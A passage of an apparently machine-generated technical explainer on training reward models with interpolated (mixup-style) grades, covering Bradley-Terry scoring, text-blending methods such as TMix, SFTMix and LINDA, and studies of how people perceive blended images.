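# Synthetic graded labels from interpolation and the reward models they produce

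## What are interpolated grades, and what would make them faithful?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a video of a robot at work. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train a second model to produce better ones. A reward model learns from examples labelled for quality, but most labels record only which of two answers is better or whether an attempt succeeded. Interpolated grades are a way to add values between good and bad. A developer mixes a good example with a bad one and uses the proportion of the good example as the mixture's grade, without anyone judging the mixture itself. For example, a mixture of three parts good to one part bad gets 0.75. A model trained on such grades may learn real gradations of quality, or it may learn only to detect how much mixing went on.

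### How a reward model gets and uses its scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design for text. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge chose and one of which the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

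P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 gives the first answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88% and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 3 has meaning only when compared with another score.

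The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model, and only the ranking of the answers matters.

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. In the basic version, the push toward an answer is proportional to its margin over the average, so an answer 3 points above average gets three times the push of an answer 1 point above. Most recipes also penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as, so the size of a score gap determines how much drift a better answer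 justifies. A reward model can therefore rank answers perfectly and still train a policy badly because the gaps between its scores are wrong.

### Why pairs are not enough

A choice between two answers shows which one is preferred, but not by how much. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain, because a system choosing between a safe, dull action and one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous needs an estimate of how bad the disaster is. Strength also helps predict comparisons that nobody made. For example, if A is strongly preferred to C but only slightly preferred to B, then B should be preferred to C.

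The Bradley–Terry formula infers the gap in quality between two answers from how often people choose one over the other, but pairs with very different gaps can produce the same frequency. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two hypothetical pairs. In one, the worse answer has an obvious spelling error. In the other, the worse answer gives dangerous health advice, while the better one is accurate. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the formula assigns them the same gap. Real datasets usually hold only one comparison per pair, which gives no frequency from which to estimate the gap. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising across different comparisons.

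The direct remedy is to ask people how much better the better answer is. Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers state how much they would pay for the improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same quantity it was tested on, but the gap shows that the choices had not supplied that information.

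Human judgement is the main expense, and asking for strength as well adds little to it. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from an AI judge costs under a cent. Interpolated grades need neither kind of judge once the two real examples being mixed, called the endpoints, have labels. This saves a lot of money compared with human ratings but little compared with an AI judge. The better argument for blending over using an AI judge is control, because the developer can choose a grade such as 0.6 and build an example to match.

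Grades do not automatically help, whatever their source. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists several ways in which developers have fed graded human feedback into the Bradley–Terry loss. The Llama 2 team required a wider score gap, or margin, for stronger preferences. The makers of the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. Another approach replaced the binary label with targets such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Developers chose all of these numbers by hand, with no model of how people arrive at a grade. Llama 3's developers later dropped the margin because, according to Lambert, its benefit shrank with scale. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can recover the true ranking of items better than keeping the grades. That result covers ranking, which is all that best-of-N selection needs, but leaves open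 whether grades help when the size of score differences matters.

### From mixup to a grade

The blending recipe comes from image classification. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on weighted averages of random pairs of training examples, and averaged the labels with the same weight:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two endpoints, for instance the pixel values of two photographs, and y₁ and y₂ are their labels. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the first endpoint's share of the blend x̃. If x₁ is a cat, x₂ is a truck and λ = 0.7, the network receives an image of a cat with a faint truck showing through, and its target is 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. A target like this, with values between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, is called a soft label.

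For each blend, the recipe draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends only on α. As α approaches 0, the draws converge to 0 or 1 and mixup becomes ordinary training. At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. Above 1, the draws cluster around one half, and at α = 8 more than 95% of them fall between 0.25 and 0.75. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, Zhang and colleagues found improvements with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the networks underfit, meaning they failed to learn the training data properly.

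That range worked best for classification, but it is awkward for grading. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws lie within 0.1 of an endpoint, and only about one in six falls between 0.25 and 0.75. Most of the blends are therefore near-copies of real examples, and few are the intermediate cases a grader would want.

The difference reflects mixup's purpose. Large networks can memorise their training data and then behave erratically just outside it. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network whose predictions change in a straight line between training examples, because that is about the simplest behaviour available and avoids needless swings. Mixup reduced the error of ResNet-50, a common network, from 23.6% to 22.1% on ImageNet. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that it also brought networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. Both studies tested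 networks on ordinary, unblended examples. The soft labels had to improve performance on those examples, but a label such as "70% cat" did not have to describe a blended picture accurately.

Turning mixup into a grading scheme takes one substitution. Put the good endpoint first and label it 1, put the bad endpoint second and label it 0, and the label formula becomes

ỹ = λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 0 = λ.

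The mixing weight is now the grade. The arithmetic is the same as before, but a grade of 0.7 places an output on a single scale of quality, while a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck divides a picture between two categories. A reward model trained on these grades will then place real outputs on that quality scale.

λ gives a blend's position between two endpoints, but it doesn't measure how far apart the endpoints are. Whitfill and Slocum's spelling pair and medical pair would both run from 0 to 1, so a half-and-half blend would get 0.5 in each, even though half of a medical hazard is far worse than half of a typo. Grades can be comparable across pairs only if the endpoints' labels already are.

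### Three senses of "faithful"

A reward model's scores can be faithful to quality in order, in spacing or in probability. They are faithful in order if better outputs get higher scores, and in spacing if equal steps in quality give equal steps in score. A score meant as a probability, such as the chance that a reader will find the output acceptable, is faithful if it matches the observed frequency. This agreement is called calibration.

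In this example, we assume that the quality of five blends of one good and one bad answer rises evenly with λ, and that the share of readers who accept each blend also rises with λ. Four reward models might score the blends as follows.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 | Faithful in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who accept it | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | |
| Even scores | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | order, spacing, probability |
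| Squeezed scores | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | order, spacing |
| Lopsided scores | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | order |
| Flat scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | probability |

A model that gives all five blends a score of 0.5 is well calibrated, because readers accept them half the time overall. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a model scores better answers higher than worse ones.

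The lopsided scores preserve the order of the blends but not the spacing between them. They work as well as the even scores for best-of-N selection, since the top answer is the same, but they can seriously distort policy training. For example, suppose one policy always produces the middling blend (λ = 0.5), while another produces the λ = 0.75 blend half the time and the worst blend the other half. The steady policy has the higher average quality, 0.5 against 0.375. Under the lopsided scores, however, it averages 0.05 and the erratic policy averages 0.475, so training would favour the erratic policy even though the scores rank every pair of blends correctly.

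The usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, cannot detect this. Kaufmann and colleagues devised a measure that can, the Pearson distance correlation. Across many pairs of items, it correlates the size of the true quality gap with the size of the score gap, ignoring which item came out ahead. A value of 1 means ideal spacing, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distances. Stretching or shifting all the scores does not change the value. Over the ten pairs among the five blends, the even and the squeezed scores both reach 1, and the lopsided scores reach about 0.65. The measure needs the true qualities, which real datasets generally lack. Using λ in their place for interpolated grades would assume the very thing in question.

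### What has to be true of the blends

Interpolated grades can teach a reward model about real outputs only if the blend resembles an output that a person or a policy might produce, and its quality is proportional to λ. The table is based on the second assumption.

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) makes the second assumption explicit by using two weights, one for mixing the data and one for mixing the labels. Standard mixup sets them equal, but they don't have to be. When people estimated the mix in blended photographs, their answers followed an S-curve rather than a straight line.

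Each assumption can fail without the other. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, averaged a handwritten 1 with a handwritten 5 and got something very like a handwritten 8. The blend passes for a real digit, but its label, half 1 and half 5, is wrong. They call this manifold intrusion, which happens when a blend falls among real examples whose label conflicts with its own. Two photographs laid over each other fail the opposite way. A viewer may judge the proportions quite well, but the blend doesn't look like a real photograph.

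The same problem can occur with text. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blended the internal representations of two questions and had a language model turn the result back into a sentence. An even blend of a question about what the Milky Way is and one about the year Mercury was discovered produced a request for the name of a planet, which belonged to neither original category. At λ = 0.9, a question about the speed of racehorses blended with one about the meaning of Phi Beta Kappa became a question about the speed of a New York taxi. That is an ordinary request for a number and not even partly a request for a definition, despite the 10% weight on the Phi Beta Kappa question.

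These cases concern categories, so they apply to grades of quality only by analogy, but similar examples are easy to construct. Replacing one step of a sound four-step proof with a false step from a failed attempt gives a λ of 0.75, measured by share of steps, but makes the proof worthless. Splicing two answers that each make sense but recommend opposite things may produce a result worse than the bad endpoint. The formula cannot give a grade that low, because λ never falls below 0.

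If quality is not proportional to λ, the reward model learns a distorted scale. A developer could measure the distortion by having people rate a sample of blends, then correct the labels. Unrealistic blends cause a problem that is harder to detect. The reward model may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of quality, such as the faintness of an overlaid image or the seam between two spliced passages. It would then grade new blends almost perfectly, because they contain the same traces. A mediocre answer that somebody actually wrote has no such traces, so the model's accuracy on blends would not show how well it scores that answer.

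## How can two answers be blended when they are text?

Mixup can average two photographs because pixel values are numbers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies 70% of the way from "sorry" to "tomorrow". Answers also differ in length, so it is unclear which words to pair. Researchers have instead averaged the numbers that a network computes from text, cut and pasted words, trained a model to write an intermediate sentence, or averaged two models and generated text with the result.

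### Averaging vectors instead of words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, and is therefore easy to average, unlike the token itself. The model's layers then update these vectors in turn, based on the surrounding tokens. The vectors each layer outputs are called its hidden states, and they can be averaged in the same way.

Chen, Yang and Yang (2020), in *MixText*, built a method called TMix on this. Two texts go separately through the lower layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. At layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random, TMix merges their hidden states,

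h̃ = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂,

and the merged states continue through the remaining layers to a classifier. The target is the usual interpolated label, with the same λ. Chen and colleagues picked those three layers because earlier work had found syntax and meaning there, while layer 3 does best on surface features such as sentence length.

A TMix blend exists only as vectors inside the network, so nobody could read it to check its grade. TMix also merges texts position by position, combining the fifth token of one with the fifth of the other, whatever their roles in their sentences. Kim, Jeong and Cho (2021) object in *LINDA* that averaging tokens this way may not amount to averaging sentences. TMix replaces λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so the first text always gets at least half the weight. That rule would have to change before anyone used TMix for grades, because with the good answer first,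 it would never produce a grade below 0.5.

The effect of blending depends on the layer where it happens and on which examples are paired. Park and Caragea (2022) compared several versions on BERT in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 90.0% without blending, 88.8% with random blends at the first layer and 89.5% with random blends just below the classifier. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a sentence, the figures were 79.4%, 75.0% and 78.3%. Random blending lowered accuracy at both depths, but less near the classifier. Pairing an easy example with an ambiguous one raised accuracy to 90.3% and 79.6%, slightly above the results without blending, using 57% of the training data.

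*MIXPRO* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2023) paired each text with a rewritten version of itself. A second language model wrote these versions, keeping the label in some and flipping it in others, as when "The movie is great" becomes "The movie sucks". Across five tasks with 32 training examples each, performance rose by an average of 5.08%. That figure also includes any benefit from the extra texts and varied prompt wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of blending. Pairing is still a good idea for grades, because if two answers differ in little except quality, blends of them will also differ in little else.

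### SFTMix

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SFTMix*, applied vector blending to instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on example requests and responses. They first tuned a reference model in the ordinary way and saved several checkpoints. At each checkpoint they measured the model's perplexity on every response, which is low when the model gives the response a high probability. They defined the model's confidence in an example as the negative of its average perplexity across checkpoints, then used this to split the dataset into a confident half and an unconfident half.

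The model that they actually wanted to tune sees equal numbers from both halves in each batch, in random pairs. For each position n, up to the length of the shorter response, SFTMix averages the last hidden states and the correct next tokens:

Z̃ₙ = λZₙ(confident) + (1 − λ)Zₙ(unconfident)

Ỹₙ = λYₙ(confident) + (1 − λ)Yₙ(unconfident)

If the next word is "Paris" in one response and "blue" in the other, and λ is 0.7, the target is 70% "Paris" and 30% "blue". No text continues that way. The blend loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's prediction from Z̃ₙ, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The total is

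loss = ordinary next-token loss + 0.2 × blend loss.

Xiao and colleagues drew λ from Beta(0.5, 0.5), so about 41% of draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and a third fall between 0.25 and 0.75.

SFTMix scored modestly higher than ordinary tuning on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval-2 for every model and dataset in the main comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on 52,000 examples, the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, rose from 4.36 to 4.58. On AlpacaEval-2, which counts how often GPT-4 prefers an answer to a reference model's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. In 200 human judgements, SFTMix won 42.5% and lost 26.5%, with the rest tied. Average accuracy on four medical question sets rose by about 1.5 points.

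Those gains depended on giving the blend loss a small weight. When Xiao and colleagues raised the weight from 0.2 to 1, the win rate fell to 8.3%, below that of ordinary tuning, and with the blend loss alone it fell to 7.3%. A reward model that gets all its intermediate grades from blends would rely on them much more than SFTMix does.

An example can have low confidence without being bad. Of the 50 examples in which the model had least confidence, 56% asked for creative writing, such as a name for an online shop, and the rest were noisy or unanswered requests. Xiao and colleagues also tried pairing examples by quality instead of confidence. They replaced half of the dataset's responses with better ones from GPT-4 and blended across the two halves. With blending, the MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 5.54 to 5.45, and the win rate fell from 12.0% to 11.2%. This is the closest that SFTMix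 comes to blending good answers with bad ones, but it is weak evidence about grades, because λ only set the mixture of next words and the model never had to predict how good an answer was.

### What a blended vector gives away

Averaging leaves a mark on a vector's length. Take two vectors u and v of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared length of their blend is

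‖λu + (1 − λ)v‖² = λ² + (1 − λ)² + 2λ(1 − λ)c = 1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − c).

Unless c = 1, every blend is shorter than its endpoints.

| Length of the blend | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| λ = 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

If real answers all have length 1, a length of 0.71 is enough to identify a blend. The length is the same at λ and 1 − λ, so it shows how even the mixture is but not which answer dominates. A reward model can infer which one dominates from any feature that separates good endpoints from bad ones. Together the two cues nearly determine λ, provided c is similar from pair to pair. Neither requires the model to learn what a half-good answer is.

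Real hidden states vary in length, which makes the cue less reliable. Two answers to the same prompt may also point in nearly the same direction, and then little of the effect remains, as the last column of the table shows. The shortcut is therefore most dangerous for blends of unrelated texts.

### When labels equal to λ add nothing

Grades on blended vectors may also be redundant. The layer that produces a reward model's score is often linear, according to *RewardBench* (2024). In *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), the hidden states first combine into one "reward embedding", and a final layer turns that into the score. If the final layer is linear, the score of an embedding h is

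s(h) = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Blend two embeddings and the score blends with them:

s(λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂) = λs(h₁) + (1 − λ)s(h₂).

Suppose training has already fitted the endpoints exactly, so the good answer scores 1 and the bad one scores 0. The blend then scores λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 0 = λ, which is its label. The squared error is zero, and so is its gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. Adding any number of such blends would therefore leave the model unchanged.

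Blends have some effect while the endpoint scores are still wrong, but they only restate the endpoints' errors. If those errors are e₁ and e₂, the blend's error is λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂. Suppose the model scores the good answer 0.8 instead of 1 and the bad one 0.2 instead of 0. The errors are −0.2 and +0.2, so they cancel in an even blend, and the blend's error is zero even though both endpoint scores are wrong.

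Any new information must therefore come from non-linear steps between the blend and the loss. In TMix, the blends still pass through a non-linear classifier and often several BERT layers. SFTMix averages the last hidden states, so the only non-linear step left is the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Xiao and colleagues show that the softmax alone is enough to keep the blend's gradient from being a weighted sum of the endpoints' gradients. A logistic loss on soft targets prevents the exact cancellation for a similar reason. Park and Caragea's results are consistent with this explanation, since blending just below the classifier, where little of the network remains, changed accuracy less than blending at the first layer.

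However, new information may not be about quality. Suppose a developer rescales each blend to length 1 to hide the shortcut in the table. Rescaling is non-linear. If the endpoints are at right angles and a linear layer scores them 1 and 0, it now scores their even blend 0.5 ÷ 0.71 = 0.71. This differs from the label of 0.5, so training has an error to correct, but the error comes entirely from the rescaling.

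### Blends that people can read

Splicing replaces a span of one text with a span of another, so the result is still text. *SSMix* (Yoon, Kim and Park, 2021) does this using saliency, a measure of how much each word influences a classifier's prediction, to keep the words that matter most. The natural interpolated label for a splice weights the two texts' labels by their shares of the words. A person can read and grade the result, though it may not be something anyone would write.

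The share of words a splice takes from each answer is a poor guide to its meaning. In the review "The movie is great", changing "The movie" to "This film" replaces half the words without changing the verdict, while changing "great" to "awful" replaces a quarter of them and reverses it. Saliency can help find the word that determines the verdict, but a label based on word counts gives that word no extra weight.

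Kim and colleagues instead trained a model, LINDA, to write the intermediate sentence. It builds on BART, a language model that encodes a sentence as vectors and decodes vectors back into a sentence. LINDA encodes two sentences, resizes the two sets of vectors to the same number, takes a weighted average and decodes the result. They trained it on a million pairs of Wikipedia sentences to give both originals a high probability, each in proportion to its weight in the average. A model could do this by storing the two sentences side by side without mixing them, so they also masked some words, added noise and penalised long vectors to keep the encoded sentences close together.

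The output is usually a proper sentence, and the share of words it has in common with each original changes in step with the mixing weight, but its meaning changes less evenly. An even blend of a glowing film review and a scathing one produced "The plot is both perfect and cliched in its message", which arguably fits a label of 0.5. A 60:40 blend of another such pair described the film as very entertaining and omitted the complaint that it was superficial. A third blend, of two review fragments, produced two invented release dates and no opinion.

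One series of blends runs from a sentence about a creek to a sentence about a man who failed to recover his family's property. Although the weight on the second sentence rises in equal steps, the subject of the text changes abruptly in the middle. The text is about the creek at weights from 0.1 to 0.4, somebody called Kenny taking over a family business at 0.5, and the man from 0.6 to 0.9.

Because an interpolated label might not match the sentence LINDA generated, Kim and colleagues also trained a "teacher" classifier on the real examples and used it to label the blends. Interpolated labels did better for sorting questions by type. For film reviews, the nearest thing in these tests to a scale of quality, the teacher's labels did better when training data were plentiful. On one inference test, accuracy was 77.6% without blends, 77.1% with interpolated labels and 78.0% with the teacher's.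 These gaps are small. With only five examples per class, too few to train a useful teacher, interpolated labels raised accuracy on short film reviews from 59.8% to 63.5%, although results varied by more than four points between runs. Interpolated labels are therefore better than nothing when data are scarce, but once a competent judge is available, it is better to have the judge grade the blend, even though this gives up the main advantage of interpolation, which is not needing a judge.

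### Averaging two models

A developer can also blend the writers and leave the writing alone. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tuned two copies of one language model towards different rewards. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then averaged the two models' weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour:

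θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

The averaged model writes ordinary text, without visible joins or shortened vectors. Averaging works because both copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. It generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

The procedure doesn't label the text. A developer could use λ as the label, but the reward doesn't always change linearly with λ. Rame and colleagues found that averaged models scored above the straight line between the endpoints' scores, which makes the models better but λ less accurate as a grade. In image captioning, one measure of word overlap rose linearly with λ and another followed a curve. In image generation, a model with 80% or 90% of its weight on the first endpoint outscored that endpoint on the endpoint's own reward, whereas a label equal to λ would have ranked the blend lower.

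These endpoints were two good models with different strengths. To get answers of graded quality, a developer would average a strong model with a weak one, but λ would still describe the model and not any single answer. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each averaged model, and its mean is 0.5 higher at λ = 0.75 than at λ = 0.25. An answer from the λ = 0.25 model would then beat one from the λ = 0.75 model about 36% of the time, and labels based on λ would put all of those pairs in the wrong order.

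Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, used averaged models as extra training examples for an "introspector", an add-on that describes in words what a model learned during tuning. For short descriptions, such as the name of a topic, they trained it on both endpoints' descriptions, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. This worked less well for full sentences about complicated behaviours, so for those they fixed λ at 0.5 and had a language model write one description that covered both endpoints. As with LINDA's film reviews, a label written for the blend worked better than weighting the two original labels.

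### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language-model reward model on blends of good and bad answers labelled by λ and then tested it on real answers of middling quality. A fair test would need a second reward model trained on the same endpoints without the blends. A linear final layer already gives in-between scores to in-between embeddings, so a sensible spread of scores would not by itself show that the model had learned anything from the blends. The closest work on text reward models, *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), makes new training examples by adding random noise to each answer's embedding. It does not mix good answers with bad ones or assign graded labels.

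Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, come nearest to the idea, with pictures. They train models that answer questions about images. For each question they keep the correct answer fixed and pair the clean image, the winner, with a blend of that image and another, the loser. The model's score for an image is the average log-probability per token that it gives the answer, times a constant. The loss is

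loss = −log σ(score with clean image − score with blend − (1 − λ)).

Here λ is the clean image's share of the blend. To bring the loss down to 0.69, the clean image's score has to lead by 0.1 at λ = 0.9 and by 0.8 at λ = 0.2. The mixing weight sets the size of the gap between the two scores, just as an interpolated grade would. Jin and colleagues rescale the share before using it, because the ratio "cannot directly reflect the true characteristics of the data".

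They report that the method improved the models' general performance. It trains the answering model directly, with no separate reward model, and both sides of every pair have the same answer text. Here λ measures how much of the picture is left, so a model could learn that scale perfectly and still be unable to tell a mediocre answer from a good one.

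## Does the mixing weight match the quality people see?

A developer who uses λ as a grade assumes that a person would give the blend about the same grade. Nobody appears to have checked this for blended answers. Researchers have done a simpler test with blended photographs, asking people how much of each original they can see.

### What people see in a blended photograph

Collins and colleagues recruited 159 people for three experiments. They took pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, and averaged each pair pixel by pixel.

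In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, 70 people were shown eleven blends of each pair of photographs, from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in steps of 0.1, and picked the one they thought other people would most likely call an even mixture. On average they chose blends close to λ = 0.5, but individual choices varied a lot. The experiment had several versions, and the midpoint was 0.15 or more away from 0.5 in at least one version for 101 of the 249 pairs, but in all versions for only 9. Some of the variation is noise, since people who saw the same pair twice typically changed their choice by 0.1.

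Another 81 people estimated λ directly. They saw a blend, learned which two categories it contained, and set a slider to the proportions they thought it had. The median estimate was right for even blends but followed a rough S-curve, rising fastest around the middle. λ therefore puts the blends in the order people see them, but equal steps in λ don't look equal. Estimates for single images could be much further off. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one even blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Some images had only two judges, so one odd answer could shift the average considerably. People were also least confident about even blends, which are the ones a developer would most want to grade.

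Both groups knew which categories to look for, but the remaining eight people did not. For each of 100 blends, they gave percentages for what others would see. The probability they put on the blended categories had a correlation of only 0.52 with λ, and 38.3% of their probability went to categories that were not in the blend. The study was tiny, with two people per image. The scoring also spread some probability over every category that a participant had not ruled out, which may have raised the 38.3%.

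A larger experiment also found that people often name only one of the two photographs in an even blend. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, showed even blends to 300 people for a tenth of a second each and asked them to type what they saw. People named just one photograph in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%. The strength of a photograph's edges and fine detail alone predicted the named photograph 74% of the time, while brightness did not help. People would probably name both more often if they had longer to look.

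In categorical perception, what people perceive jumps between categories while the stimulus changes smoothly. Goldstone and Hendrickson's *Categorical Perception* (2010) describes an experimental test: people should find it easier to tell two things apart when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even if the physical difference is equal. An S-curve in people's answers fits this idea but doesn't establish it, because the task can produce the curve. Someone who sees a picture as 60% rabbit and must answer "duck" or "rabbit" may say "rabbit" every time, so the answers can jump even if perception changes smoothly. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* raises this problem for speech sounds, and McMurray's *The myth of categorical perception* (2022) describes the effect in speech as an artifact of task demands.

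Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used this kind of forced choice. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit", had an image generator draw the results, and showed 300 pictures to 19 people. The answers switched from duck to rabbit within about 0.03 of the midpoint. Around the switch, the share of "rabbit" answers rose four to seven times as fast as the mixing weight, depending on how strongly the generator followed its instructions. The forced choice could account for much of that steepness, but not for the curve that Collins and colleagues found, because their slider allowed answers in between.

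Hu and colleagues also tested eight image classifiers on the pictures. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at lower rabbit weights than people did, between 0.36 and 0.46. A developer who checked λ against a classifier instead of a person would get a different correction.

### Accurate labels and useful labels

If λ doesn't match what people see, the obvious fix is to use people's estimates as labels instead. To test this, Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 ordinary photographs plus the 2,070 blends from the slider experiment, changing only the blends' labels. They then compared the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs with the labels that many people had given those photographs, using cross-entropy, which is lower when the match is closer.

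| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 ± 0.12 |
| Equal probability for all ten categories | 2.16 ± 0.14 |
| λ, as in mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 |
| People's estimates of λ | 1.78 ± 0.12 |
| People's estimates, softened by their uncertainty | 1.48 ± 0.06 |

People's estimates did slightly worse than λ, although the intervals overlap. Adding people's uncertainty gave the best result. The less confident people were about a blend, the more probability Collins and colleagues spread from its two categories across all ten. If they used the standard smoothing formula, their settings put almost half of the probability for a typical even blend on the eight categories not in it. This changes the label drastically, but it matches what the eight unprompted participants reported seeing.

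The comparison doesn't show whether people's uncertainty helped. Softening the λ labels by a fixed amount might have worked equally well, but the table doesn't include that test. Collins and colleagues also fitted an S-curve to each pair of categories and used the curves to correct the labels in a full run of mixup. The cross-entropy was 1.16 with the correction and 1.15 without it.

These results do not count against human judgement, because a label can be useful without being accurate. Mixup's labels only have to improve predictions on real photographs, but a reward model has to produce the grades themselves, so a wrong label trains it to give a wrong grade. The good result for λ in the table is therefore no evidence that λ is an accurate grade.

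In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people relabel handwritten digits that a generative model had made by mixing two digits. The original labels came from a classifier's probabilities, so the study doesn't test the mixing weight λ, but no person had checked those labels either. People's majority answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the images, compared with 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

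Pavlovic and colleagues then trained a small network on the original synthetic labels. On images where people disagreed with one another, it scored 88.0% against the original labels but 56.3% against people's majority answers. The same network trained on people's soft labels scored 65.1% against the majority answers, so a developer who tested only against the original labels would have picked the network that agreed less with people.

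### Labels based on area

CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one photograph and pastes it onto another. It is the picture equivalent of splicing text, and its label depends on the share of the area:

λ = 1 − (area of the patch ÷ area of the image).

Suppose a patch from a photograph of a bird covers 30% of a photograph of a dog. The label is 70% dog and 30% bird, even if the patch contains only sky and no bird.

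Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, measured how often this happens. They used a segmentation program to outline the main object in every training photograph, then calculated a second weight from the object pixels still visible in each blend:

λ(object) = visible object pixels from the first image ÷ visible object pixels from both.

The two weights differed by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.587. In 13.3% of blends, the patch contained none of its object, yet the label gave that object's category an average of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the patch completely hid the object underneath, but the label still gave that object's category 45.4%. The mismatch was worst for small objects, because a random rectangle usually misses them.

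Nauen and colleagues then replaced only the labels. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 74.0% to 75.9% for one family of networks and from 75.3% to 76.3% for another. Unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment, more accurate labels produced better networks. One likely reason is that counting pixels gives a precise correction and removes labels for objects that aren't in the image, while an average of a few people's slider settings is noisy.

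Earlier corrections used a neural network's behaviour to estimate which parts of a picture are important. *Saliency Grafting* (2021) weights each image by how much of its salient region survives the cut. *TdAttenMix* (2025) averages the area share and the share of a network's attention. SnapMix, one of several such methods in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022), uses a map of the regions that drive a classifier's decision. In the tests by Nauen and colleagues, SnapMix scored about three points below plain CutMix on the first family of networks and half a point above it on the second, so correcting the weights can do more harm than leaving them uncorrected.

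Answers also contain background, such as greetings, restatements of the question and general cautions, so labels based on word counts can be wrong in the same way.

### When a blend is a real example of something else

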